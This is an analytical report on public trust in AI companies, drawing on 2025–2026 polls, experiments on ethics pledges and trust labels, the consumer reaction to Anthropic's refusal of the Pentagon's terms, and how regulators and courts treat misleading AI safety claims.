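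Reuters and Ipsos asked whether AI companies had done enough to prevent harm (International Business Times, *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI*, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers trust in the people who run AI companies. Pew's latest question was about technology leaders in general (Ludwig, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*, 2026). The largest survey came from an AI company, Anthropic (2026), which had the polling firm YouGov question almost 52,000 people.

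| Poll | When, and how many people | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 November to 11 December 2025; 51,993 people aged 16 and over | Trust in AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use | 15% trusted them |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | 17–23 February 2026; 5,119 adults | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or none |
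| Gallup | 4–11 May 2026; 3,270 adults | "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" | 27% said "a lot" or "some" |
| International Business Times (Reuters/Ipsos) | September 2026; US adults | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worried that they had not |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% had little or none |
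| Ludwig (Pew) | November 2026; US adults | Confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's best interests | 33% had confidence, the lowest for any group in the survey |

In the Quinnipiac poll, only 3% of respondents had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 45% had none.

### Whether trust is falling

Pew's figure of 59% for companies was the same in 2024, but only because the two parties' supporters moved in opposite directions. The share with little or no confidence fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and people who lean Republican, and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and people who lean Democratic.

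Views of the government changed more. Distrust of its ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The presidency changed hands between the two surveys, so many people were probably judging the administration in office at the time. If attitudes to AI companies are becoming partisan too, they may depend less on what the companies do about safety.

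Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Trust fell further among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

The commercial polling firm Morning Consult tracks "net trust" in ten AI brands, which is the percentage of people who trust a brand minus the percentage who distrust it. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) found that the average rose from about 6 points in early 2025 to 12 in October, then slipped to 8.5 by April 2026. Trust in AI companies was therefore already low in early 2025 and has not collapsed since.

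### Trusting a product, trusting a company and letting it govern itself

Laughlin put Americans' net trust in ChatGPT at +18, but their net trust in AI companies to use AI responsibly at −14. The questions differed, since the first was about whether the brand would "do the right thing", but the 32-point gap is still a good reason not to treat ChatGPT's popularity as approval of the industry.

Many Americans have no opinion on whether they trust particular AI companies. In March and April 2026, 73% had none on Anthropic and 44% had none on OpenAI. This weakens the argument that a company risks its reputation when it makes a public promise. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause only weeks earlier, but most Americans had no opinion of the company that could get worse. These figures don't measure its reputation among customers, officials or possible recruits.

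Letting a company govern itself requires more trust than using its product. In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults who should have the final say when the government and an AI company disagree about safety. Its report, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), found that 49% chose the government and 16% the company, while the rest were unsure. Asked about the rules that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

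People hold that preference for government even though Pew found less confidence in the government than in the companies. Laughlin also found that the federal government had lower net trust to use AI responsibly than AI companies did, at −28. In a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI, according to Labow (2026) in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. People who expect the government to regulate badly may still object to companies policing themselves.

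### Support for independent safety standards

Outside checks are far more popular than either companies or politicians. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 9% were opposed. This result is more persuasive than one from a poll that mentions no drawback to safety. In Verasight's poll, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and the same share wanted companies to be required to publish their safety test results.

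Groups that work on AI policy have found similar support. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters in which majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, AI companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies. The institute campaigns for strict rules, but its result is consistent with those of pollsters who have less interest in the outcome.

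People agree much less about who should do the checking. In August, Just Capital, an organisation that rates companies on how well they serve the public, asked 1,000 adults who should monitor AI safety. According to its *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), 23% chose a federal agency like the one that approves medicines, 18% chose an industry coalition, 13% chose an international board of experts and 20% were unsure.

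The people who told Quinnipiac that they wanted independent standards probably also disagree about what "independent" means. Under the White House accord, AI companies hire their own auditors. Some respondents would probably accept that arrangement, while others would say that an auditor paid by the company is not independent.

### How wording changes the answer

Polls that seem to cover the same subject can get very different results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, includes an example from two international surveys in spring 2025. Pew asked whether people trusted their government to regulate AI "effectively", and Ipsos asked whether they trusted it to do so "responsibly". The table shows the American results beside two other contrasts.

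| Subject | One poll | Another poll |
|---|---|---|
| The US government as a regulator of AI | 44% of Americans trusted it (Pew, in Stanford HAI) | 31% trusted it (Ipsos, in Stanford HAI) |
| Leaders of AI companies | 74% had little or no trust in them (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run AI companies (Laughlin) |
| Independent checks | 86% supported independent standards (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 29% put independent watchdogs among the three best ways to make AI serve humanity (Anthropic) |

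The YouGov and Quinnipiac results on leaders probably differ because having no trust in someone is different from thinking them untrustworthy. A person who has never heard of an AI company's chief executive may truthfully report having no trust in them, but would hesitate to call them dishonest. In YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a November question about major AI companies, respondents judge the leaders themselves, so the results are not directly comparable with Quinnipiac's.

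The gap over independent checks has a simpler cause. Quinnipiac's respondents had to give up only some speed to support the standards. Anthropic's had to choose three measures from a list, and more of them chose making companies legally liable for harm (47%) or putting safety before growth (44%) than chose watchdogs. Most of the 71% who left watchdogs out may well have favoured them.

Offering a middle option also changes survey results. Pew regularly asks whether people are more excited or more concerned about AI. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle answer. Roser compared five surveys with different wording and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. The negative lean of American opinion is therefore much more certain than any one percentage.

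How a pollster recruits people also affects the results. Roser used only surveys that recruit at random, and left out panels that anyone can join. In one poll of such a panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%. Pew, Gallup and AP-NORC all recruit at random, so their numbers deserve more weight than Just Capital's, which come from a non-random online sample.

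### Anthropic's survey of its own industry

In Anthropic's survey, 15% of people trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use, the lowest share for any institution in the survey. The federal government got 20% and independent experts got 43%. Anthropic had a stake in the results, but bias is unlikely to explain the low figure, because a company that wanted to mislead people would have had more reason to hide it than to invent it, and the other polls also show low trust.

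Anthropic's total includes people who skipped the question or answered "don't know," so some of the other 85% had no opinion, and 85% is not the share who distrust AI companies.

A sponsor can also influence a survey through what it asks and how it presents the answers. The question was about "AI companies", so the result is no more embarrassing for Anthropic than for its rivals. It could help a company that presents itself as the careful one in a distrusted industry. In its announcement, Anthropic also goes from the public's wish for regulation to its own policy proposals, which include mandatory independent testing of the most advanced models. The results it published include no question about those proposals. Readers could easily conclude that the public had endorsed Anthropic's plan, when people had only said they wanted the government involved.

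Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points for the survey, but that covers only random sampling error. The 52,000 respondents came from YouGov's panel of people who signed up to take surveys online. If panel members differ from other Americans in ways that the weighting misses, the large sample won't correct the resulting bias.

Anthropic did publish the survey's dates, sample sizes, weighting and limitations, which lets outsiders make these criticisms. The survey is good evidence that few Americans want AI companies to make the decisions, but weak evidence for any particular remedy.

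### Why people use AI more without trusting it more

Pew found that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Pew changed its question between those years, so the true rise may be somewhat different, but Laughlin found a similar rise, from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026.

Growth may have stalled since then. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults, most of whom took part in both. The share who said they had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22% in February and March to 16% in June and July. Summer holidays might explain some of the drop.

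The simplest explanation for rising use is that people find chatbots helpful. In Pew's survey, 30% of adults said chatbots improved their productivity and 5% said they harmed it. Someone can ask a chatbot for a recipe without having a view on whether the company would stop a dangerous model. Respondents to Laughlin's survey also tended to trust themselves to use AI responsibly, with a net score of +16.

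Another reason is that people worry more about society than about themselves. Pew found that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 31% expected a negative effect on their own lives. Avoiding chatbots would do little to protect anyone from the wider effects. People also don't choose all of their AI use. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which appear whether or not people want them, and some employers expect staff to use AI.

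None of these surveys tested which explanation matters most, but they show that people can use AI without approving of how companies develop it. Adults under 30 are among the keenest users, yet in Pew's survey 48% expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

Anthropic found that people who used AI daily both at work and at home trusted AI companies more, along with every other institution it asked about. Experience may have reassured them, or trusting people may have been quicker to start using AI. The difference may also reflect demographics, since these users tended to be young, male and university-educated. One survey at a single point in time cannot separate these explanations.

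### Trust in other countries

Americans are unusually distrustful by international standards. The table combines Morning Consult's figures for ChatGPT with figures in Stanford HAI's report from an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries.

| Country | Net trust in ChatGPT, spring 2026 | Trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| India | +73 | 65% |
| Brazil | +56 | 48% |
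| Indonesia | +55 | 76% |
| Germany | +22 | 49% |
| Japan | +21 | 32% |
| United States | +18 | 31% |
| Britain | +11 | 39% |
| Canada | +3 | 40% |

The United States had the lowest trust in its own government of all 30 countries. Canadians trusted their government more than Americans did but trusted ChatGPT less, so a general habit of trusting institutions can't fully explain how much people trust ChatGPT. Laughlin found that net trust in ChatGPT fell over the year in the United States, Canada and Australia, and rose in the other 12 countries with published trends.

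Neither column measures trust in AI companies' safety claims. The nearest international figure in Stanford HAI's report is that in 2025, 48% of people across the 30 countries trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, compared with 47% the year before.

Three in five Britons have an unfavourable view of AI companies, according to Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* shows that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Morning Consult's American data, however, rank AI tenth for distrust among 198 kinds of business, level with social media and not far behind tobacco.

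### What business customers think

Researchers know much less about the businesses that buy AI, and many of the figures come from firms that sell it or advise on it. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, which has a commercial interest in the subject, ran the largest survey, of 48,340 people in 47 countries. According to Stanford HAI's account of the results, 58% of employees used AI at work regularly or fairly regularly, and 53% trusted it for work. In most of Europe and North America, between 40% and 48% trusted it.

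That survey measured employees' trust in AI tools, which is different from a buyer's trust in the company that supplies them. Employees may use AI tools without having had any say in choosing the supplier. The online samples also over-represented educated city-dwellers in some poorer countries, such as Nigeria.

Sales are also weak evidence of trust. Anthropic announced a partnership with Tata Consultancy Services, a large Indian technology firm, which will give Claude to 50,000 staff and build products for banks and other regulated industries. The figure comes from Anthropic, the seller. The deal suggests that Tata expects Claude to be useful, but not that it believes Anthropic's statements about catastrophic risk.

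Some advice to business buyers repeats the public polling. *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*, by the technology analyst firm Futurum Group, warns that distrust is a strategic risk for both AI suppliers and their customers. Its evidence of distrust is Anthropic's 15% figure, so it should not count as a second source.

Outsiders also can't assume that big companies have checked the AI they use. Just Capital looked for nine kinds of public information about AI at 1,002 American companies, most of them large, and found none at 498. Only 14% had a published policy that mentioned human oversight of AI, and 10% had one about preventing harm. Some companies may do more than they publish.

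### Whether a pause would raise trust

Just Capital's August survey also asked whether a pause in AI development would change people's trust. Of those surveyed, 55% said they would trust AI models more, including 17% who said they would trust them a lot more, and 51% said they would trust AI companies more. If these answers reliably predicted how people would react, a company could gain trust among much of the public by pausing development.

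A real pause might not raise trust as much as these answers suggest. People are poor at predicting how they will feel about something that has not happened, and it is easy to say they would trust AI models "a little" more, as 38% did. Respondents may also have been expressing support for a pause more than predicting their reaction, since 72% of the sample wanted development to pause or slow down. A real pause would come with details that the question left out, such as who paused, for how long and whether anyone checked. News coverage would include critics who called it a publicity stunt, and some people would never hear about it.

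Among those who thought a pause would make no difference, 43% said it would not change their distrust of AI. That answer may be more reliable because it describes an attitude people already have. People's behavior, such as downloading and uninstalling chatbot apps in early 2026, is better evidence than either answer. The best test would measure trust in a company before and after it actually paused, and compare people who had heard about the pause with people who had not.

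## What changes people's trust in a company

People's trust in a company can change within days, but often for reasons that have little to do with how safe its products are. In experiments, people trusted sellers more when the sellers had signed an ethical statement, and trusted AI systems more when the systems carried a badge. In February 2026, Americans rushed to download Anthropic's chatbot when the company refused the Pentagon's terms. That same week, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

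### Signing an ethical statement

Sellers can sign an ethical statement whether or not they are honest, so in theory buyers should take little notice of it. Barrios, Bertomeu and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics and Illusions*, tested this in a laboratory market by looking at what changed when sellers signed one. The sellers had private information and published a report before buyers bid in a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid.

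Signing did not reduce misreporting, but it made buyers trust the sellers significantly more, which often shifted the terms of the sale in the sellers' favour. Suppose, for illustration, that sellers exaggerate by $20 on average, so an item they report as worth $100 is really worth about $80. A buyer who knows this can subtract $20 and lose nothing. If the buyer subtracts only $10 because the seller signed, the buyer values the item at $90 and may overpay, even though the seller is no more dishonest than before.

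Barrios and colleagues also used a statistical model of the market to estimate what would happen if buyers reasoned better. Prices became more accurate when the simulated buyers properly accounted for their uncertainty about sellers' ethics. But some bias remained even when buyers judged sellers' ethics more accurately, so telling people more about who they are dealing with might not be enough.

The experiment carries over fairly well to pledges like the White House accord, which companies can sign without giving up much. AI companies do have critics and journalists who can point out a broken promise, though a false safety claim is harder to detect than an overpriced item. The effect could also be smaller for AI companies because so many people already distrust them.

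### Certification labels

Many people who will never read an audit report would notice a label on a product. *Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on a fictional label for "trustworthy AI". In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Some saw the label with an explanation, others saw no label, and all then rated the system on seven-point scales.

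| Study | Participants | Label compared with no label | Trust in the system's competence | Intention to use such systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, recruited through social media and direct messages | Plain label | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232, recruited the same way | Plain label | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| 2 | The same 232 | Label listing seven requirements | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846, chosen to resemble the British population | Label listing seven requirements | +0.79 | +0.64 |

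The longer label listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI from European Union guidelines. It raised trust in the system's competence by about half a point more than the plain label did, although it gave people no further evidence that the system met the requirements. The effect was much smaller in the third study, whose sample was the largest and most representative.

In that study, some people rated two systems that screened job and university applications, and others rated two that recommended music and television series. The label worked about equally well in both groups, so people did not seem to want stronger evidence when more was at stake.

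Seeing a label on one system also made people trust the unlabelled one less. People who rated a labelled system gave the unlabelled one 3.92 out of 7 for competence, compared with 4.21 from people who saw no labels. The drop might be smaller in ordinary life, because the experimenters told everyone that the unlabelled system had not received a certification label, while shoppers often don't notice when a label is missing.

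The participants had good reason to trust the label, because the experimenters told them that a specialised foundation had awarded it after a panel of experts checked the system. If that had been true, more trust would have been justified. The experiments therefore show that people respond to a label, but not whether they can tell a strict label from a lax one.

People who work with AI seem to care who issues a label. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 of them, mostly software developers and engineers, about labels that rate a model's performance and energy use. Their trust depended most on the credibility of the issuing body and how easy the label was to use. They disagreed about whether companies should be allowed to certify themselves. One interviewee compared the label to those on washing machines and called it "very consumer-friendly,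 if what it says is true".

Fischer and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no evidence that an AI trust label increased trust. Its researchers suggested that labels help most when people find a system moderately trustworthy, and do little when they already trust or distrust it strongly. If so, a safety label might do less for a frontier AI company than one did for the fictional MyJob.

Even so, the results suggest a risk in the audits promised under the White House accord. If an undemanding auditor awarded a safety badge, a careful company that refused it could look worse than careless ones that displayed it. The careful company would then have a commercial reason to get the badge too, even if its managers thought it meant nothing.

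### False claims about using AI

Another experiment tested how people react when they discover that a claim was false. In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a fictional company that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. They then imagined falling ill and receiving less money than they expected, and learned whether the company had in fact used AI to calculate the payment. The table shows their average attitude to the company, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best).

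| | It used AI | It did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| It had said that it used AI | 2.49 | 2.44 (false boast) |
| It had said that it did not use AI | 2.12 (false denial) | 3.39 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla found that among companies that said they did not use AI, those that had lied scored 1.27 points lower than those that had told the truth. Among companies that said they used AI, lying made almost no difference to the score. The researchers conclude that people punish companies for falsely denying that they use AI, but not for falsely claiming to use it. They suggest that people have come to expect companies to exaggerate their use of AI, but suspect that a company hiding it is doing something worse.

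Comparing the scores down each column gives a different result. Insurers lost more by falsely claiming to use AI than by falsely denying it. An insurer that did not use AI scored 2.44 if it had claimed to and 3.39 if it had been honest, a difference of 0.95 points. For an insurer that did use AI, denying it lowered the score by only 0.37 points. Reading along the rows shows whether people's opinion depends on a claim turning out to be true, but the columns are more useful to a company deciding whether to lie, because it already knows whether it uses AI.

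Neither comparison isolates the effect of lying, because people also seem to have disliked insurers that used AI or said they did. Averaging the two honest companies and the two dishonest ones largely removes that problem, since each pair includes one company that used AI and one that said it did. The honest pair averaged 2.94 and the dishonest pair 2.28. Lying therefore lowered ratings by about two thirds of a point, so these results don't show that companies can exaggerate without consequence.

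This experiment's results apply less well to safety claims. Many people would rather their health insurer did not use AI, whereas almost everyone wants an AI company to test its models, so a false boast about testing might cause more anger. A company that hid a danger it knew about would be more like the insurer that made a false denial. The biggest difference is that every participant learned the truth a moment after reading the claim, while the public seldom finds out so clearly whether an AI company's claim is true.

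### What people want to hear from an AI company

Little research has tested AI companies' own safety statements in this way. The closest study is *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025). In February 2024, 600 people in Singapore rated short descriptions of unnamed AI companies. Each description covered five features, such as the standards a company follows, and each feature had three versions, which made 243 possible companies. Every participant rated 40, and the researchers discarded each participant's first 13 ratings as practice.

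Openness made the most difference to trust. A company that gave "full explanations" of how its technology works scored 1.82 points higher than one that gave none, and selective explanations added 0.87 points. A company that considered the benefits of its technology for society and listened to customers scored 1.52 points higher than one that did neither. Performance made little difference, perhaps because participants assumed that the technology would do what they needed. Being able to work in a variety of complex environments added 0.14 points.

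Participants also preferred outside rules to a company's own. Following national standards instead of internal ones raised a company's score by 0.47 points, and following international standards raised it by 0.62. This fits the American polls in which large majorities wanted independent checks.

The descriptions did not suggest that ordinary people could understand the explanations. Prissé and colleagues infer that simply explaining the technology in public gives people confidence. If so, a company could gain trust by publishing a long technical document that few people can understand. But some participants may have reasoned that a company willing to explain itself fully would be easier for experts to check, which is a sensible reason to trust it more.

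Participants had to take each description as true, so the experiment measures what people value in a company, not whether they can spot an empty claim. None of the five features concerned dangerous capabilities or a promise to stop. A better test would show some people a binding safety policy and others a vague one of the same length, then compare how much each group trusted the company.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

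Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the closest thing to a real-world experiment on a costly signal. The company had supplied Claude to the US military for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted that its AI suppliers allow "any lawful use" of their models.

On 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. He said that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that today's AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. He also said the department had threatened to stop using Claude, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove these limits.

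The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*).

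The refusal was expensive, and Amodei knew what the department was threatening when he made it. But the $200 million was a maximum, and a week later Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the label did not affect the vast majority of customers, only those using Claude directly in work for the department.

The refusal was good evidence that Anthropic would give up money to keep two limits on military use, but much weaker evidence that the company tests its models well or protects them from theft.

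Some critics gave Anthropic little credit even for the refusal. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, said Amodei "caused this mess" by exaggerating what AI could do. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* also quotes Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, who called it "applaudable" that a company had stood up to the government.

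### What users did

App users reacted immediately. The table shows estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower, reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Each figure is the change from the previous day in the United States, and a dash means Lee gives no figure for that day.

| | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
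| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT uninstalls | – | +295% | – |

Claude's daily downloads roughly doubled in two days. On Saturday it became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store, and on Monday it passed ChatGPT in total US downloads for the first time. Almost four times as many people uninstalled ChatGPT on Saturday as on Friday, and its one-star reviews rose by 775%. On Monday Altman said the Pentagon deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

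These percentages make the shift look larger than it was. Lee gives no number of uninstalls, and ChatGPT's daily American users were only 2% below the previous week's level. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. On Monday 2 March, Claude's daily users worldwide rose by 10% and ChatGPT's by 3%. If Claude began the day with 1 million users and ChatGPT with 60 million, Claude gained 100,000 and ChatGPT 1.8 million.

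The figures are also estimates, and the firms that make them disagree about ChatGPT. Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT's downloads fell on 1 March, both in the United States and worldwide. Digiday's *In graphic detail* reports that another research company, Similarweb, estimated that they rose almost 4% that day, to 312,210, while Claude's rose 69%, to 185,510. Both firms show a surge in Claude's downloads, so the surge is more certain than any drop in ChatGPT's.

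### Other explanations for the switch

Claude was already becoming more popular before the dispute. It ranked 124th in Apple's American store on 28 January and 42nd just before Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI for putting adverts in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Claude had stayed in the top ten since then, which would mean the dispute moved it up a few places. But Lee writes that Claude climbed more than 20 places in the week before it reached first, in which case the dispute may have had a much larger effect.

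Earlier growth and advertising explain why Claude was close to first place, but they cannot easily explain a 51% jump in downloads on one Saturday, three weeks after the Super Bowl. They explain the sudden wave of ChatGPT uninstalls even less well. The dispute almost certainly caused much of what happened that weekend.

It is harder to tell which part of the dispute people were reacting to. OpenAI's deal came within hours of Anthropic's punishment, so some people may have been rewarding Anthropic and others punishing OpenAI. Claude's downloads rose sharply on Friday, probably before most people had heard of OpenAI's deal, which suggests the refusal had some effect of its own. But ChatGPT's downloads rose too, by 14% that day compared with their usual 2%, so some of Claude's increase may have come from publicity about AI in general.

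One measure of online opinion suggests that people were punishing OpenAI more than rewarding Anthropic. The analytics firm Pulsar scored how positively people discussed each company between 20 February and 4 March, on a scale of 0 to 100. After the deal, OpenAI's score fell 6.2 points, from 55.5 to 49.3, while Anthropic's rose 2.7 points, from 61.2 to 63.9. People who post about AI companies are not typical of the public, but these figures are a reason to doubt that Anthropic's principles alone drew the new users.

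Party politics probably contributed too. Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", which may have made it more appealing to his opponents. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that people calling for a boycott of ChatGPT also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump. Anthropic had also recently made switching easier by letting new users import the memory another chatbot had stored about them.

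Sales to businesses are even weaker evidence. Among organisations that pay for generative AI, the share using Anthropic rose from 29% to 56% in the year to March 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp reported by Digiday. Almost all of that year came before the dispute.

### Whether the shift lasted

Sensor Tower's figures end on 3 March, so they don't show whether the new users stayed. People were still leaving ChatGPT that day, when uninstalls rose by another 8%. Downloading a free app takes a minute, and some of the people who tried Claude that weekend may have gone back to ChatGPT within days. But revenue from Claude subscriptions bought in the app rose by 28% on the Friday and 25% on the Saturday, which suggests that some people were committed enough to pay.

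Later surveys do not show that the dispute made Anthropic widely trusted. In March and April, most Americans still had no opinion of the company. In June, Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to decide whether a model was safe. The government was chosen by 30% and Anthropic by 14%, while 56% said they did not know enough about the situation. Verasight did not ask this before the dispute, so the figures cannot show whether the dispute changed anyone's mind.

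Corporate customers may have reacted differently from the public. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei says Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured business buyers that its models are less risky than its competitors'. He has an interest in saying so, but he also hears from these customers directly.

The damage to Anthropic lasted. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the Pentagon's move to other suppliers. That month, an appeals court refused to suspend the supply-chain label. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to a Korean report that cites the BBC, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). This was about two months later than planned because Claude was built into so many systems. The department had meanwhile expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

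### Why visible acts count for more than policies

In the week of the dispute, Anthropic also replaced the safety policy that contained its promise to pause. This change probably mattered more than the loss of a military contract to anyone worried about catastrophic risk, but it drew little public reaction. Digiday concludes that people were responding to the visible dispute rather than to policy details they couldn't see.

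The download figures cannot prove this, because they show only the net gain. The change of policy may have put some people off Claude while the dispute attracted many more. Others may have read about the new policy and agreed with it. But no campaign against the policy matched the one against ChatGPT, in which people posted guides to deleting an account and moving to Claude.

The reaction to OpenAI's deal also suggests that people paid little attention to the details. Altman said the agreement included the main protections Anthropic had wanted, against domestic mass surveillance and against weapons that use force without human responsibility. Some critics may have had good reason to doubt that the wording was as strong, or that OpenAI would enforce it. But most people saw a simpler story, in which Anthropic had said no to the Pentagon and been punished, and OpenAI had taken its place.

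Most people have good reason not to read safety policies. Comparing two versions of Anthropic's policy takes hours and some technical knowledge, and one person switching chatbots would have little effect on the company. Relying on a visible sacrifice by the company or an expert's label is a sensible shortcut.

When the public rewards visible acts, it also encourages the imitation that Rosenstock worried about. Anthropic could not be sure in February that refusing the Pentagon would win it customers, but its rivals have now seen that it did. The next company to defy a government in public will know that it may gain users, so the same act will be somewhat weaker evidence of principle. Less visible precautions, such as protecting model weights or delaying a training run, bring no such reward unless the public hears about them.

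Labels could help with this if their issuers were strict. Suppose an independent body had awarded Anthropic a safety label partly because of its promise to pause, and had withdrawn the label in February when the company dropped the promise. People who would never read the policy would then have had something simple to react to.

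## How regulators and courts treat safety claims

People who read an AI company's safety policy usually have no contract with the company that covers it, so they can't sue merely because the company broke a promise. But the company may be liable under existing law if its claims misled customers or investors. The California Attorney General advised AI businesses in 2025 that existing state law applied to them. Newer laws also require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

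| Law | Operative words | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" | Usually an order to stop; breaking the order costs over $50,000 per violation |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business acts | Up to $2,500 per violation, in suits by public officials |
| Securities and Exchange Commission, Rule 10b-5 | "any untrue statement of a material fact" | Fines, surrender of profits, damages to investors |
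| California's SB 53 | "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" given to the European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

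### Misleading customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Companies must have evidence for a factual claim before they make it.

In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv Technologies of exaggerating how well its AI-powered scanners detected weapons. One school's scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student. Evolv settled without paying a fine. It agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

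A similar case about a frontier model would be harder to win. A school buys a weapons scanner to find weapons, so a false claim about detection is obviously material. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes may not care how its maker tests unreleased models. The FTC would have to show that claims about such testing affect customers' choices, though the wave of ChatGPT uninstalls in February suggests that a company's conduct matters to some customers.

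State attorneys general enforce similar laws, sometimes with much larger penalties. California's test is whether a statement is likely to deceive members of the public. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of pelvic mesh implants. The trial court had set the penalty at only $1,250 per violation but counted hundreds of thousands of misleading communications.

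### Misleading investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors. Under Rule 10b-5, a false statement is unlawful if a reasonable investor would think it important and the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Investment advisers face stricter rules, which the SEC used in its first cases on "AI washing", or exaggerating a company's use of AI. In March 2024 two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges. Delphia had falsely told clients that it used their data in AI that helped choose investments.

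In *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, Elsayed (2026) counts an ethics pledge with "no policy, board, or audits" behind it as another kind of AI washing. Such a pledge is harder to prosecute than Delphia's claim, because courts give companies a lot of room to state ideals. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken its published ethics code. The court called such a code "inherently aspirational" and held that publishing one was not a claim that everyone obeyed it.

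By that reasoning, investors would find it hard to sue over Altman's promise to resist the concentration of power, but easier to sue over xAI's rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a named test. The law therefore gives cautious companies a reason to make vaguer safety claims.

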